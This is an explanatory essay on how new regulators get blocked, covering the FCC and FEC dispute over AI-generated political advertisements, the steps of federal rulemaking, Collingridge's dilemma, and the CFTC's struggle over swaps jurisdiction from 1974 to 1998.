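# Why new regulators of risky technologies get blocked: derivatives, other financial cases and frontier AI

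## How a regulator gets power over a new technology, and who can stop it

In the United States, a federal agency can bind a company or a person only if Congress has given it that power in a statute, which lawyers call statutory authority. Agencies have repeatedly faced technologies that Congress did not have in mind when it wrote their statutes, including privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on a price, rate or event) in the 1990s, crypto-assets in the 2010s, and now frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These change from month to month, so a legal definition tied to today's models would soon cover the wrong ones. An agency that sees danger in a new technology has to find authority in an old law or get it from Congress, and many people can stop it from doing either.

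A small dispute in 2024 illustrates most of the difficulty of gaining power over a new technology. In May, Jessica Rosenworcel, chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, proposed that radio and television stations announce on air when a political advertisement contained AI-generated content. The FCC claimed authority under the Communications Act of 1934 and a 2002 campaign finance law, neither of which mentions AI. Within two weeks, Sean Cooksey, the Republican chair of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, objected. In a letter to Rosenworcel, Cooksey (2024) wrote that parts of the plan fell within the FEC's "exclusive jurisdiction" and asked the FCC not to let any new rule take effect until after the November election.

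The FEC did not write such a rule itself. In September 2024 it voted against opening a rulemaking on AI in campaign advertisements, and confirmed only that an existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another campaign also covers AI. The FEC had a better claim to the subject than the FCC, whose authority to carry out its plan was disputed. But most FEC members seemed to believe that they lacked the authority to go further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). Two years later there was still no federal statute on AI in campaign advertisements. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites a count of 220 partly AI-made advertisements in the 2026 campaign, 27% of them with a disclaimer.

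The FCC had an easier time regulating AI-generated voices in phone calls. In February 2024 it ruled that they count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on automated calls. The ruling made AI robocalls illegal unless the person called had consented. It required no new statute or rule because Congress had happened to choose a broad enough word.

### From statute to binding rule

If existing law does not cover the new technology, the agency has to go through a longer process. The table lists the usual steps and who can interrupt each one.

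| Step | What the agency does | Who can stop it, and with what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Finds a grant of power that covers the technology, or asks Congress for one | Congress, by doing nothing; other agencies, by claiming the same subject |
| Concept release or advance notice (optional) | Publishes questions | Other agencies, by joint public statements; Congress, by a moratorium; the agency's own members, by a tied vote |
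| Proposed rule | Publishes a draft and its legal basis | The White House, by review of the draft |
| Comment | Collects and considers objections | Industry, by contesting the evidence and asking for more time |
| Final rule | Publishes the binding text | The White House, by a second review; Congress, by riders, budget cuts or a vote of disapproval |
| Court review | Defends the rule | Industry, by suing; courts, by setting the rule aside |

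An agency that is unsure about a rule can ask for public comment before proposing one. *The Rulemaking Process* (2013), from the Office of the Federal Register, describes the advance notice of proposed rulemaking as a formal invitation to help shape a rule. Financial regulators often use a concept release, which is a published set of questions, for the same purpose. Neither document binds anyone, but opponents often fight them anyway, because an agency that asks about an activity implies that it may have power over it. In 1998 a concept release on derivatives from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) provoked a law suspending the agency's power to write rules for them.

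Some inquiries stall even sooner. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has six members and needs four votes to act. When the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned it in 2023 for a rule on deceptive AI advertisements, the members deadlocked on whether to invite public comment on the petition. One Republican commissioner told his colleagues that the petitioners "should take this up with Congress", Bloomberg Government reported. Two months later the FEC agreed to invite comment on a second petition, then took over a year to reject it.

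An agency's notice of a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, must cite its legal authority for the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). The agency therefore cannot leave the question of its power for later. Before publication, draft rules with large economic effects or important policy consequences go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. *Federal Rulemaking Process*, published by ATF, the federal firearms regulator, lists an OIRA review at this point and another before the final rule. OIRA also circulates drafts to other departments, so a rival agency can object privately.

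For decades, independent commissions such as the FCC, the FEC and the CFTC were not subject to this review. An executive order extended it to them in February 2025. The president gained further control over them in June 2026, when the Supreme Court allowed the at-will removal of the heads of most such agencies, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports.

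The public then usually has at least 30 days to comment. An industry can use this stage to try to change the agency's mind and to put on record the objections that a court will later read. Delay can also make a proposal miss the event it was meant for, without anyone having to defeat it on its merits, as happened with the FCC's advertising proposal and the 2024 election. The FCC adopted the proposal by three votes to two in July 2024 and set a deadline of 19 September for replies to other people's comments, which was later extended to 11 October. *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election* (Neenan, 2024) reports that by then Brendan Carr, the FCC's senior Republican and an opponent of the plan, was predicting that no rule would arrive before the election.

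Congress can step in at any stage, with tools that differ greatly in strength. It can pass a moratorium, a law that forbids an agency to make certain rules for a set time. It can cut the agency's budget or forbid it to spend money on a particular rule, often through a rider, a provision attached to a must-pass bill on another subject. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it can cancel a final rule by simple majorities in both chambers, without the 60 votes that most Senate bills need, if the president signs or Congress overrides a veto. The agency may not then issue substantially the same rule unless a later law allows it. Rules that an agency finishes late in a presidential term are the most exposed to cancellation, because the next Congress gets a new period to vote on them.

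A separate bill against a rule is the weakest of these tools, because opponents can block it like any other bill. They blocked one that Republican senators proposed against the FCC's AI disclosure rule (Law360, *GOP Senate Bill To Bar FCC's AI Disclosure Rule Blocked*). A rider attached to a spending bill is much harder to stop, because a member who dislikes it has to vote against the whole bill.

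Courts act last, but agencies and their opponents consider them from the start. A company harmed by a rule can sue, and a judge can set the rule aside if it goes beyond the statute or if the agency reasoned badly. Cooksey's letter relied on one such case, in which a federal appeals court held in 1988 that the Postal Service could not add its own disclaimer requirements to political fundraising mail because that subject belonged to the FEC. More recent Supreme Court decisions have further limited how broadly agencies can read old statutes.

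The process is lopsided. An agency has to get through every one of these steps, and an opponent needs to win at only one.

### Three recurring obstacles

Agencies that warned about derivatives, and those now trying to oversee frontier AI, ran into the same three obstacles again and again.

A jurisdictional gap is an activity that no agency clearly has power over, or that several agencies claim but none oversees. Overlapping claims are common in American government and usually do little harm. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites a 2016 count in which the average US statute delegates power to almost three executive agencies, and the legal review site Jotwell notes that fifteen agencies have some role in food safety. Problems arise when the agencies' combined powers don't cover the whole activity. The FCC conceded that it had no authority over streaming services,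 and the campaign finance law that the Federal Election Commission enforces mostly doesn't cover issue advertisements, which are about a policy rather than for or against a candidate. An AI-made issue advertisement on a streaming service would have fallen outside both agencies' authority, even if each had used all its powers.

Inter-agency opposition means that one part of government tries to stop another from acting. It may take the form of a joint statement, a rival claim to the subject, or an objection during White House review. Some of these disputes may not really be between agencies, so each case needs checking. In 2024 the FEC's vice chair, the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, wrote to support the FCC's plan three days after the FEC's chair, Cooksey, attacked it. She argued that "no one agency currently has the jurisdiction or capacity" to deal with the whole issue, according to ABC News'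 *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*. Carr, an FCC commissioner, sided with Cooksey, so party seems to predict these positions better than agency does.

Legislative timing is the mismatch between Congress's calendar and the moment an agency needs a law. A bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends has to start again. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna were still reintroducing a bill on fraudulent AI advertisements in 2026, as The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) reports. Timing can also help opponents take away an agency's power. Large must-pass bills tend to pile up at the end of a session, often in the lame-duck weeks when the old Congress still sits after an election, and a short provision in one of them can become law with little debate.

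Regulatory gaps last for years partly because congressional committees divide up subjects in much the same way as the agencies do. House and Senate rules assign each subject to a committee, which writes the statute and usually gives the new power to an agency it already oversees. The committee then holds hearings on the agency's conduct and, in the Senate, generally examines the nominees to run it. The firms under that agency lobby the committee's members and donate to their campaigns. A bill that moves power from one agency to another therefore moves influence from one committee to another, and the committee that would lose influence is often the one best placed to delay the bill.

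Power over AI advertisements is also divided. The Senate Rules Committee and the House Administration Committee handle the FEC's statute, while the commerce committees handle the FCC's. In May 2024, the Senate Rules Committee approved a bill that would amend the FEC's statute to require disclaimers on some AI advertisements. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that merging agencies would not solve the problems that divided power creates. They recommend tools that make agencies work together, such as formal agreements and jointly written policy.

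### Collingridge's dilemma

Slow legislation is a bigger problem when people can't tell early which technologies will cause harm, and Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that they generally can't. When a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", as *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes from his book.

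*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many effects of a technology appear only once people have built it into products and used it on a large scale, so regulators can't easily learn about them early through study alone. The same growth makes the technology harder to regulate later, because by then firms have invested in it, customers rely on it, and both have reasons to lobby.

Spending on AI political advertisements shows how short the early period can be. According to figures cited by Jones Walker, it rose from less than $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle to more than $137 million in the 2026 cycle. When the FCC proposed regulating these advertisements in 2024, the market barely existed and the proposal relied on a forecast. Two years later the market was large and harder to control, but researchers still disagreed about the harm, and some thought most of the new material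 was closer to caricature than to deception.

People draw opposite lessons from the dilemma. Some conclude that government should act early. One writer urged regulating AI "early and often", and the bioethicist Wendell Wallach called for "upstream" governance, before a technology becomes entrenched. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) criticises both. The critics have a point, since Collingridge himself wrote that early knowledge is too thin to warrant control. His answer was to stop relying on forecasts and to prefer decisions that can be reversed if they prove wrong. That seems to favour regulators gathering information and writing rules with an expiry date, rather than banning a technology or doing nothing.

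### The case for the checks

Not every blocking point is a defect. Unelected officials write the rules, and the Congressional Research Service gives this as a common reason for Congress to delegate cautiously. Agencies can also misjudge a risk or try to extend their authority. The free-speech group FIRE, for example, told the FCC that it was seeking "to regulate beyond its purview". Even a mild inquiry can unsettle lawful business, because firms that signed contracts on one understanding of the law may doubt whether the contracts will hold.

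Some of the objections to the FCC's plan to require labels on AI-generated content in political advertisements were good. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, called the plan a change to political speech "at the eleventh hour" that served one party. That accusation is about motive and is hard to test. His practical objections were stronger. The rule would have required a label on a broadcast advertisement but not on the same advertisement online. Carr also expected lawyers to tell their clients to label everything to be safe, as TV Technology's *FCC’s Carr Opposes Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Content in Political Ads* reported. The proposed definition was broad enough to support his prediction. The FCC's notice in the Federal Register (2024) covered images, audio or video "generated using computational technology" to depict a person or event, which,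 read literally, includes a lot of ordinary digital editing.

The worry about free speech also had some basis. Federal courts have since struck down two California laws on political deepfakes and permanently barred Hawaii from enforcing its own. Courts might have struck down a federal rule too, although the FCC was proposing a disclosure requirement rather than a ban.

The weakness of these checks is that they seldom test whether the warning is correct. Cooksey needed only to argue that the FCC was the wrong agency and that the autumn of 2024 was the wrong time. He did not have to show that AI advertisements were harmless, or that the FEC would deal with them if they were harmful. He could have made the same two arguments even if the warning had been entirely right.

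## 1974–1997: how swaps came to sit between two regulators

Congress created the CFTC in 1974, before there was a market in swaps, so the law didn't mention them. A swap is a private contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as fixed interest for floating interest. The first large one, according to *From bombs to boons* (Lockwood 2020), was a currency swap that Salomon Brothers arranged between IBM and the World Bank in 1981. The CFTC had power over swaps only if they counted as futures. The banks that dealt in swaps didn't want that question settled, and the CFTC eventually stopped trying to settle it.

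### What Congress gave the CFTC, and what it held back

A futures contract sets a price today for something to be delivered, or settled in cash, on a later date. Under the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936, futures on farm products had to trade on regulated exchanges. In 1974 Congress put the new CFTC in charge of administering that law and expanded the definition of "commodity" from a list of farm products to nearly any good, service, right or interest on which people trade futures. It also gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures, so no other agency could regulate the same trading.

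The Treasury Department worried that the wider definition would cover banks' private trading in currencies and government bonds. Congress responded with a list of exclusions, the Treasury Amendment. The list, which the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) reprints, covers foreign currency, government securities, security warrants and rights, mortgages, repurchase options and resales of instalment loans, unless they are traded as futures on an exchange. Banks could cite the foreign currency exclusion for swaps of dollars for yen, but no exclusion applied as clearly to swaps of one interest rate for another.

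A separate dispute arose over stocks, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stocks and the CFTC claimed authority over all futures, including those on stock indexes. In 1981 the two chairmen, John Shad of the SEC and Philip Johnson of the CFTC, agreed on how to divide authority, and Congress then wrote their agreement into law. Under the resulting split, as described in *Statement of Sheila C. Bair* (1993), the SEC regulates options on securities and on stock indexes, while the CFTC regulates futures on stock indexes and options on those futures. Futures on a single company's stock were illegal. This put swaps on one company's shares in a worse legal position than other swaps, because neither agency could have approved them if a court called them futures.

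The SEC and the CFTC continued to dispute jurisdiction after the Shad–Johnson Accord. In April 1989 the SEC approved plans by three exchanges to trade "index participations", contracts that tracked a stock index. In written answers the next month, CFTC chair Gramm (1989) classified them as futures. A federal appeals court agreed with her that August, reasoning that the CFTC alone had jurisdiction over products with features of both a security and a future. The classification of a new product could therefore determine which agency regulated it and whether it was legal.

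### An interest-rate swap in numbers

Suppose Firm A has borrowed $100 million at a floating rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees to a five-year swap with Bank B on a notional amount of $100 million. A will pay B 6% a year, and B will pay A whatever the floating rate turns out to be. They use the $100 million only to calculate the payments and never exchange it. Each year, the party that owes more pays the difference.

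| Floating rate that year | A owes | B owes | What changes hands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $6 million | $5 million | A pays B $1 million |
| 6% | $6 million | $6 million | Nothing |
| 8% | $6 million | $8 million | B pays A $2 million |

A still pays its lender the floating rate, so in every row its total cost comes to $6 million.

The largest payment in the table is 2% of the notional amount, but A can lose more than that if B fails. If rates go to 8% after the first year and B then goes bankrupt, A needs another bank to take over the remaining four years, and that bank will charge 8%. Paying 8% instead of 6% costs A $2 million a year for four years, which is worth about $6.6 million on the day of the bankruptcy. The risk in an ordinary swap is therefore smaller than the notional amount but can be larger than a single year's payments. For the whole market, the CFTC used an estimate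 that market value was about 3% of the notional amount, which gives about $860 billion for the $28.7 trillion of contracts in mid-1997.

### Why the swap might have been void

A's swap fixes an interest rate today for later dates, which is close to what an interest-rate future does. A Chicago exchange had offered futures on short-term dollar interest rates since 1981, and a bank could get a similar result by buying a string of them. The statute does not define "futures contract" (FindLaw, *Credit Derivatives*), so the CFTC and the courts had to judge by a contract's features. *The Commodity Exchange Monopoly* (Markham 1991) explains that price is the only term left to negotiate on an exchange, and that traders usually get out of a contract by entering into an opposite one. The parties to a swap, by contrast, could bargain over every term, and each had to care whether the other could pay.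 But dealers soon adopted standard forms, which made swaps more alike and strengthened the argument that they were futures.

If swaps were futures, they were illegal, because the Commodity Exchange Act allowed futures to be traded only on exchanges that the CFTC had approved, and swaps did not trade on exchanges. A party that had lost money on a swap could therefore ask a court to treat the contract as void. Lockwood describes a trader named Tauber who used this argument when Salomon Forex sued him over sixty-eight currency trades. He lost in 1993, which she attributes to the court seeing him as a sophisticated trader. But his trades were in currency, which the Treasury Amendment mentions, so a company that had lost on an interest-rate swap might have had a better case.

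### The notice of 1987 and the retreat of 1989

The futures exchanges complained that banks were competing with them by selling products that did much the same job as futures without following the CFTC's rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CFTC Urged to Scrap Ban on ‘Hybrids’*, the CFTC subpoenaed Chase Manhattan and Wells Fargo in 1987 over products that it considered illegal. A federal judge then ordered Wells Fargo to stop offering gold certificates, which the CFTC regarded as disguised options. In December 1987 the CFTC published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on off-exchange instruments. Its main target was hybrids, such as deposits whose return depended on the price of gold or oil, but swap dealers saw that the same reasoning could apply to swaps.

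On 5 April 1988 the Treasury asked the CFTC to withdraw the proposal. Under Secretary George Gould wrote that it had created "legal uncertainties that may cause serious problems in the swap markets". He also argued that some of the banks' products helped commodity producers and users protect themselves against price changes. According to the Los Angeles Times, his main complaint was that the proposal had already given people with existing contracts reason to fear private lawsuits. Officials used the same argument against the CFTC in 1998.

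The CFTC retreated. In July 1989 it issued a policy statement that it would not regulate a swap that met five conditions:

- The parties had tailored the terms individually.
- Neither party could cancel the swap by an offsetting trade, as on an exchange.
- No clearing organisation or margin system stood behind it.
- The parties made it in connection with their line of business.
- Nobody marketed it to the general public.

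The third condition was meant to distinguish swaps from futures, but it had an awkward side effect. It required dealers who wanted the CFTC's protection to go without two devices that protect traders on an exchange from one another's failure. One is a clearing organisation, which stands between buyer and seller and guarantees payment to both. The other is margin, the collateral that traders post against losses.

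With the statement, the CFTC could promise not to act against a swap, but it could not stop a party that lost money on the swap from asking a court to void it.

### The power to exempt

Only Congress could remove that risk, and it did not agree on how until 1992. The SEC opposed an earlier Senate bill, S. 207. *The Case Against S. 207* (1991), an SEC paper, called the bill "domestic protectionism" and predicted that it would ban most new hybrid securities or drive them abroad, with exceptions only at the CFTC's discretion. The final law, the Futures Trading Practices Act, let the CFTC exempt contracts between "appropriate persons", such as banks and large companies, from the exchange-trading requirement and almost all the rest of the Commodity Exchange Act. President George H. W. Bush, who signed it on 28 October 1992, said that it would "remove the cloud of legal uncertainty" over swaps.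 But Congress did not let the CFTC waive the Shad–Johnson division, so dealers in swaps on stocks still had to rely on the 1989 policy statement.

The CFTC proposed a swaps exemption within days and published the final rule in the Federal Register on 22 January 1993. The rule covered swaps between institutions and wealthy individuals, generally those with more than $10 million in assets. To qualify, a swap had to have terms that depended materially on the parties' creditworthiness. It could not belong to a standardised, interchangeable class or be traded on an exchange-like system. The CFTC made the exemption retroactive to October 1974, so it protected every qualifying swap already made.

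Of the more than thirty organisations and individuals that commented, only four futures exchanges and one commodity trade association opposed the plan. The exchanges objected that some swaps were already as standardised as futures. They also said that the CFTC was moving too fast and should wait until the dealers had set up a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that enforces binding rules under government supervision. The CFTC suspected the exchanges of stalling, and quoted their own remark about when they would be "ready to compete effectively". But it accepted their suggestion that it keep whatever power the statute gave it to act against fraud in swaps.

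That qualification mattered because the CFTC still had not said whether swaps were futures. Congress had allowed it to grant an exemption without deciding, and the CFTC wrote that it "has not made and is not obligated to make" any such determination. This suited both sides at first. The banks got enforceable contracts without conceding that the CFTC had jurisdiction, which the CFTC could still claim but did not have to prove. But leaving the question open made the exemption hard to change later, because any swap the CFTC removed from it might again be an illegal futures contract.

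The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, supported the exemption but wanted the CFTC to do more to reduce systemic risk, the risk that one firm's failure brings down others. The CFTC let the two parties to a swap take collateral from each other, which the 1989 statement had discouraged. It also agreed that a clearing house for swaps could be beneficial, but it left cleared swaps out of the exemption until somebody brought it a specific plan.

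The CFTC then granted a broader exemption for energy contracts. In April 1990 a federal judge had ruled, in a suit by the company Transnor, that certain contracts for North Sea Brent crude were futures. Traders said the ruling threatened the market. Commissioner Fowler West doubted it. In a CFTC statement that year, he cited a trade publication's finding that Brent trading in April had been higher than a year before. Energy companies, including Enron, applied for an exemption in November 1992, and the commissioners granted it on 20 April 1993 in *Exemption for Certain Contracts Involving Energy Products*. The acting chair, William Albrecht, and Joseph Dial wrote concurring opinions. Sheila Bair dissented because the order, unlike the swaps exemption, gave up the CFTC's general power to act against fraud in these contracts, and she feared that it would set a precedent.

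By October Bair was acting chair, and she told the House banking committee that two Chicago exchanges had also applied for exemptions. One of them, the Chicago Board of Trade, wanted a lightly regulated market for professionals. The exchanges had failed to bring swaps under the rules they followed, so they asked to be exempted from some of those rules.

### The warnings of 1992–1994

Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave the first prominent warning in a speech to bankers in 1992. He asked why so many borrowers would want to swap fixed rates for floating ones, and suspected that some were using swaps for other purposes. "I hope this sounds like a warning, because it is," he said. The industry replied in 1993 through the Group of Thirty, an association of senior bankers and officials. Its study group, made up of market participants, argued in a report that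 derivatives carried ordinary risks and that new public rules might discourage both new products and firms' own efforts to manage risk.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, disagreed. Its report *Financial Derivatives*, published on 18 May 1994, recommended that Congress require federal supervision of the financial soundness of every major derivatives dealer. The market was large, at least $12.1 trillion by the end of 1992 in the GAO's figures, but its concentration was more worrying. Fifteen dealers handled most of the private trading in the United States, and they had many contracts with one another. The GAO warned that if one failed or suddenly withdrew from trading, the others, including banks with federally insured deposits, could suffer, and taxpayers might have to pay for a rescue.

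The GAO also found that bank regulators supervised the banks that dealt in swaps, but securities firms and insurance companies often dealt through separate affiliates that no federal agency supervised. To close this gap, it suggested that Congress either put the affiliates under the SEC and set up an interagency commission to write common standards, or let one existing agency set the standards for all major dealers. It also wanted regulators to keep central data on dealers' exposures, set consistent capital rules and examine dealers' risk systems every year.

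Three large losses put derivatives on the front pages in 1994. In April, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced that it had lost about $157 million before tax on two swaps from Bankers Trust, a New York bank. The card maker Gibson Greetings lost about $20 million on swaps from the same bank. In December, Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy after its investment fund lost about $1.6 billion.

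Unlike Firm A's swap, Procter & Gamble's main swap, on a notional $200 million, contained a formula that multiplied changes in interest rates. Once the formula took effect, a rise of one percentage point in the five-year Treasury yield could add about 17 percentage points to the rate the company paid, so the notional amount no longer overstated the danger.

None of these losses brought down a dealer, so they were poor evidence for the chain of failures the GAO feared. Orange County's losses came mostly from borrowing heavily to buy securities whose value fell when interest rates rose, so a law on swap dealers might not have saved it. The losses were better evidence that customers did not understand what they were buying, or that sellers misled them. Regulators already had some power to act against misleading sellers, and the SEC and the CFTC both brought cases against a Bankers Trust subsidiary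 for misleading Gibson about the value of its positions.

### The bills that died

Members of Congress introduced several bills. Henry Gonzalez, chair of the House banking committee, and Jim Leach, the committee's senior Republican, sponsored H.R. 4503. According to the GAO, the bill would have required regulators to set consistent standards for capital, accounting, disclosure and examinations, and given them better access to information in an emergency. Edward Markey, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the SEC, proposed putting the unsupervised dealers under the SEC, so each plan fell within the jurisdiction of its sponsor's committee.

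Most of the officials who would have had to enforce a new law opposed it. Alan Greenspan, chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that derivatives themselves were not to blame. David Mullins, his vice-chair until early 1994, had already said that he was not impressed by the ability of regulators and Congress to design good rules for new markets. Lockwood found that officials also feared driving the business abroad, and that they pointed to ordinary companies such as McDonald's that used derivatives to reduce risk. Corrigan, now an executive at Goldman Sachs, had changed his mind. He testified that he was "hard pressed to think of sensible things" that legislation might do, because firms had greatly improved their controls. His new job is a reason to discount this, but firms had in fact built better systems since 1992.

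The SEC and the CFTC chose a voluntary arrangement with the Derivatives Policy Group, which consisted of six large securities firms. In March 1995 the firms promised to measure their risks with their own models, have others check the models, and report regularly to the two agencies. By then the 1994 bills had expired with the old Congress. Republicans had won the House in November 1994, and Gonzalez and Markey had lost their chairmanships. New versions of the bills in 1995 also failed to pass.

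The GAO eventually closed its main recommendation as "not implemented", explaining that the voluntary scheme, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had removed the urgency for Congress to act. Regulators had also declined to build a central store of data on dealers, saying they shared information informally when needed and anything more would cost too much. The GAO had also recommended annual examinations of dealers' risk systems, but the CFTC replied that its requirements for exchange trading had no equivalent for private derivatives. The GAO closed that recommendation too, noting that it had not identified any major dealer subject only to the CFTC.

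By mid-1997 the notional amount of interest-rate and currency swaps and interest-rate options was about two and a half times its level at the end of 1994. The exemption that the CFTC had issued in January 1993, without determining what a swap was, still applied to most of them.

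## 1998: the CFTC asks about derivatives and Congress suspends its power

In December 1997 the SEC proposed new rules for derivatives dealers. In May 1998 the CFTC published a list of questions about its 1993 swaps exemption, which it had left alone until then. By the end of October Congress had suspended the CFTC's power to write rules on swaps.

### Two agencies look at the same dealers

The SEC's proposal was nicknamed "Broker-Dealer Lite". Levitt (1998), the SEC's chairman, explained it to the Senate Agriculture Committee in *Regarding the Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market and Hybrid Instruments*. Firms trading derivatives that counted as securities, such as private options on government bonds, had to register as broker-dealers and meet the SEC's capital requirements. To avoid the cost, some firms had moved that business abroad and put their other derivatives in unregistered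 American affiliates. The SEC offered them a special kind of dealer that could handle both and use its own risk models to calculate its required capital. Registration was voluntary, and Levitt insisted that the SEC was claiming no new jurisdiction. But if the large firms had accepted the offer, most of their swaps would have ended up in companies the SEC supervised.

Brooksley Born, a Washington lawyer, had chaired the CFTC since 1996. In private practice she had represented a London futures exchange, and a Swiss bank in the litigation over the Hunt family's attempt to corner the silver market. She thought the 1993 exemption was out of date. Some swaps had become standardised, less expert customers were buying them, and several organisations wanted to set up clearing houses, which the exemption did not allow. In a 1997 report, the GAO had also counted 360 substantial losses by derivatives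 users, 58% of which involved complaints about how the dealer sold the product.

Michael Greenberger, who ran the CFTC's trading and markets division, described the preparations in an interview, FRONTLINE's *Michael Greenberger* (2009). His staff wrote a draft early in 1998, and in March the CFTC sent it to other regulators, Congress and the financial industry. Greenberger recalled walking into Born's office as she was hanging up the phone. She told him that Lawrence Summers, the deputy Treasury secretary, had said she would cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War. As Greenberger remembered it, Summers had 13 bankers in his office who had told him so.

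The story of the 13 bankers is famous, but there is little evidence for it. Greenberger did not hear Summers speak and was recalling what Born had told him. Born's own account in Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*, also from 2009, is milder. She remembered Summers complaining about the proposal and mentioning that industry lobbyists were pressuring him.

### The April meeting

The evidence is better for 21 April, when the President's Working Group on Financial Markets discussed the draft. Its members are the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes handwritten notes of the meeting from the files of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The note-taker is unknown, and the notes may not give the speakers' exact words.

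According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the "financial community" was "petrified" and that the CFTC would create uncertainty over trillions of dollars of transactions. He said the Treasury would announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction if Born asked for public comment. Born thought he was asking the CFTC "not to uphold the law". Rubin replied that he didn't disagree with the substance of what she was doing, but that there was a "better way to proceed". Levitt called it "problematic" for the CFTC to go ahead without the other agencies. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, worried that the business would move to London. He conceded that the Commodity Exchange Act contained contradictions, but didn't think they justified putting the market at risk.

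Born and Greenberger both remembered the argument over jurisdiction. Born said she asked Rubin for the legal analysis behind his claim and never received one. Greenberger recalled that Rubin told Born to listen to the banks' private lawyers instead of the government's, and that she promised to speak to the Treasury's lawyers before publishing anything. He said the CFTC's general counsel then tried to arrange the conversation, but the Treasury didn't respond, and Born went ahead after about two weeks. The notes support their account of Rubin's threat, but the accounts of his remark about private lawyers and the Treasury's failure to respond rest only on the memory of the CFTC's side.

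### What the CFTC asked, and what it promised

The CFTC made the concept release public on 7 May 1998, after three of its four commissioners voted for it. The release contained 75 numbered questions. Many were requests for basic facts, such as how traders learned the price of a swap and how much of the market was speculation. Others were about loosening the exemption, for instance by extending it to standardised swaps or more kinds of customer. A third set covered possible new duties for dealers, including registration, capital, internal controls, disclosure to customers, records and reports. The CFTC also asked whether an industry body could take on some of this work.

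Some of the questions concerned rules that were plainly not working. CFTC staff had reviewed a debt instrument whose buyer could lose the whole investment if an index of commodity futures fell. The formula in a companion exemption for hybrids nevertheless treated the principal as independent of commodity prices, so the instrument apparently escaped regulation. Questions about clearing were also hard to put off, because by July the London Clearing House had applied for permission to clear swaps, and the CFTC could hardly rule on the application without deciding what conditions to set.

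Alongside its questions, the CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and that traders could keep relying on all existing exemptions. It would publish any new restrictions for comment first, and they would not apply retroactively. The CFTC expected to defer to other regulators where they already had adequate standards.

Barbara Holum, the commissioner who voted no, agreed that the exemptions deserved a review but objected that the release explored kinds of regulation "that may be inapplicable to an OTC market". She had a point, because the CFTC had asked about most of the protections that apply on a futures exchange, and a nervous dealer could read the list as a plan to impose them.

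### The joint statement and the bill

Rubin carried out his threat the same day. Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998), in *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin*, expressed "grave concerns" about the release. They "seriously question the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction", they wrote, and were worried by reports that the CFTC might be increasing legal uncertainty. They were ready to ask Congress for a law. They did not say whether derivatives needed more regulation. Greenspan touched on that subject elsewhere on 7 May, saying that the market had grown up in good times and that nobody would "know how vulnerable that whole structure is until we have it really tested". Born later quoted this remark against him.

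On 5 June the three men sent a bill to Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House. It had three parts:

- The CFTC could not restrict swaps or hybrids that qualified for its exemptions, whether by a rule, an order or a policy statement, until Congress next passed a law renewing the agency's authority.
- Swaps based on securities would get some legal protection.
- The Working Group would study the market and report to Congress within a year.

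Sarah Rosen, an adviser at the White House's National Economic Council, was not convinced. She read the Treasury's draft testimony in June and wrote in an email that, without better justification, it "sounds like Treasury wants to protect the traders from regulation". She also asked what would happen if a large pension fund lost heavily on derivatives during the study.

The House Banking Committee held hearings in July on a similar bill, H.R. 4062, which gave it a say over an agency that the agriculture committees oversaw. Greenspan (1998), in *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, told the Banking Committee that the Federal Reserve supported a "standstill". An official of the OCC, which supervises national banks, said that the release "invites uncertainty" and that he saw no need for significant changes. The SIA (1998), the securities industry's trade association, wrote to the CFTC that only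 Congress could decide whether to regulate swaps. A few people in the market disagreed, including James Moore, who ran hedge and commodity funds. He told InvestmentNews that he had "no difficulty" with CFTC supervision, because "people are just screwing it up".

Summers made the fullest case against the CFTC on 30 July, before the Senate Agriculture Committee. In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, he argued that government regulates derivatives markets to protect small investors and to prevent manipulation, and that neither reason seemed to apply to most swaps. The parties were mainly large institutions, which he called "eminently capable of protecting themselves from fraud and counterparty insolvencies", and something like an interest rate would be hard to corner. He argued that anyone who wanted more regulation should first have to show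 that it was necessary. He also said there was no consensus that the CFTC had authority even to "raise questions about possible regulation of this market in the future".

Levitt made a narrower legal argument. Congress had never decided that the CFTC had authority over swaps, but in 1992 it had given the agency the power to exempt them. Levitt said the CFTC now proposed to turn this into a power to regulate swaps, by attaching so many conditions to the exemption that they amounted to a new system of rules.

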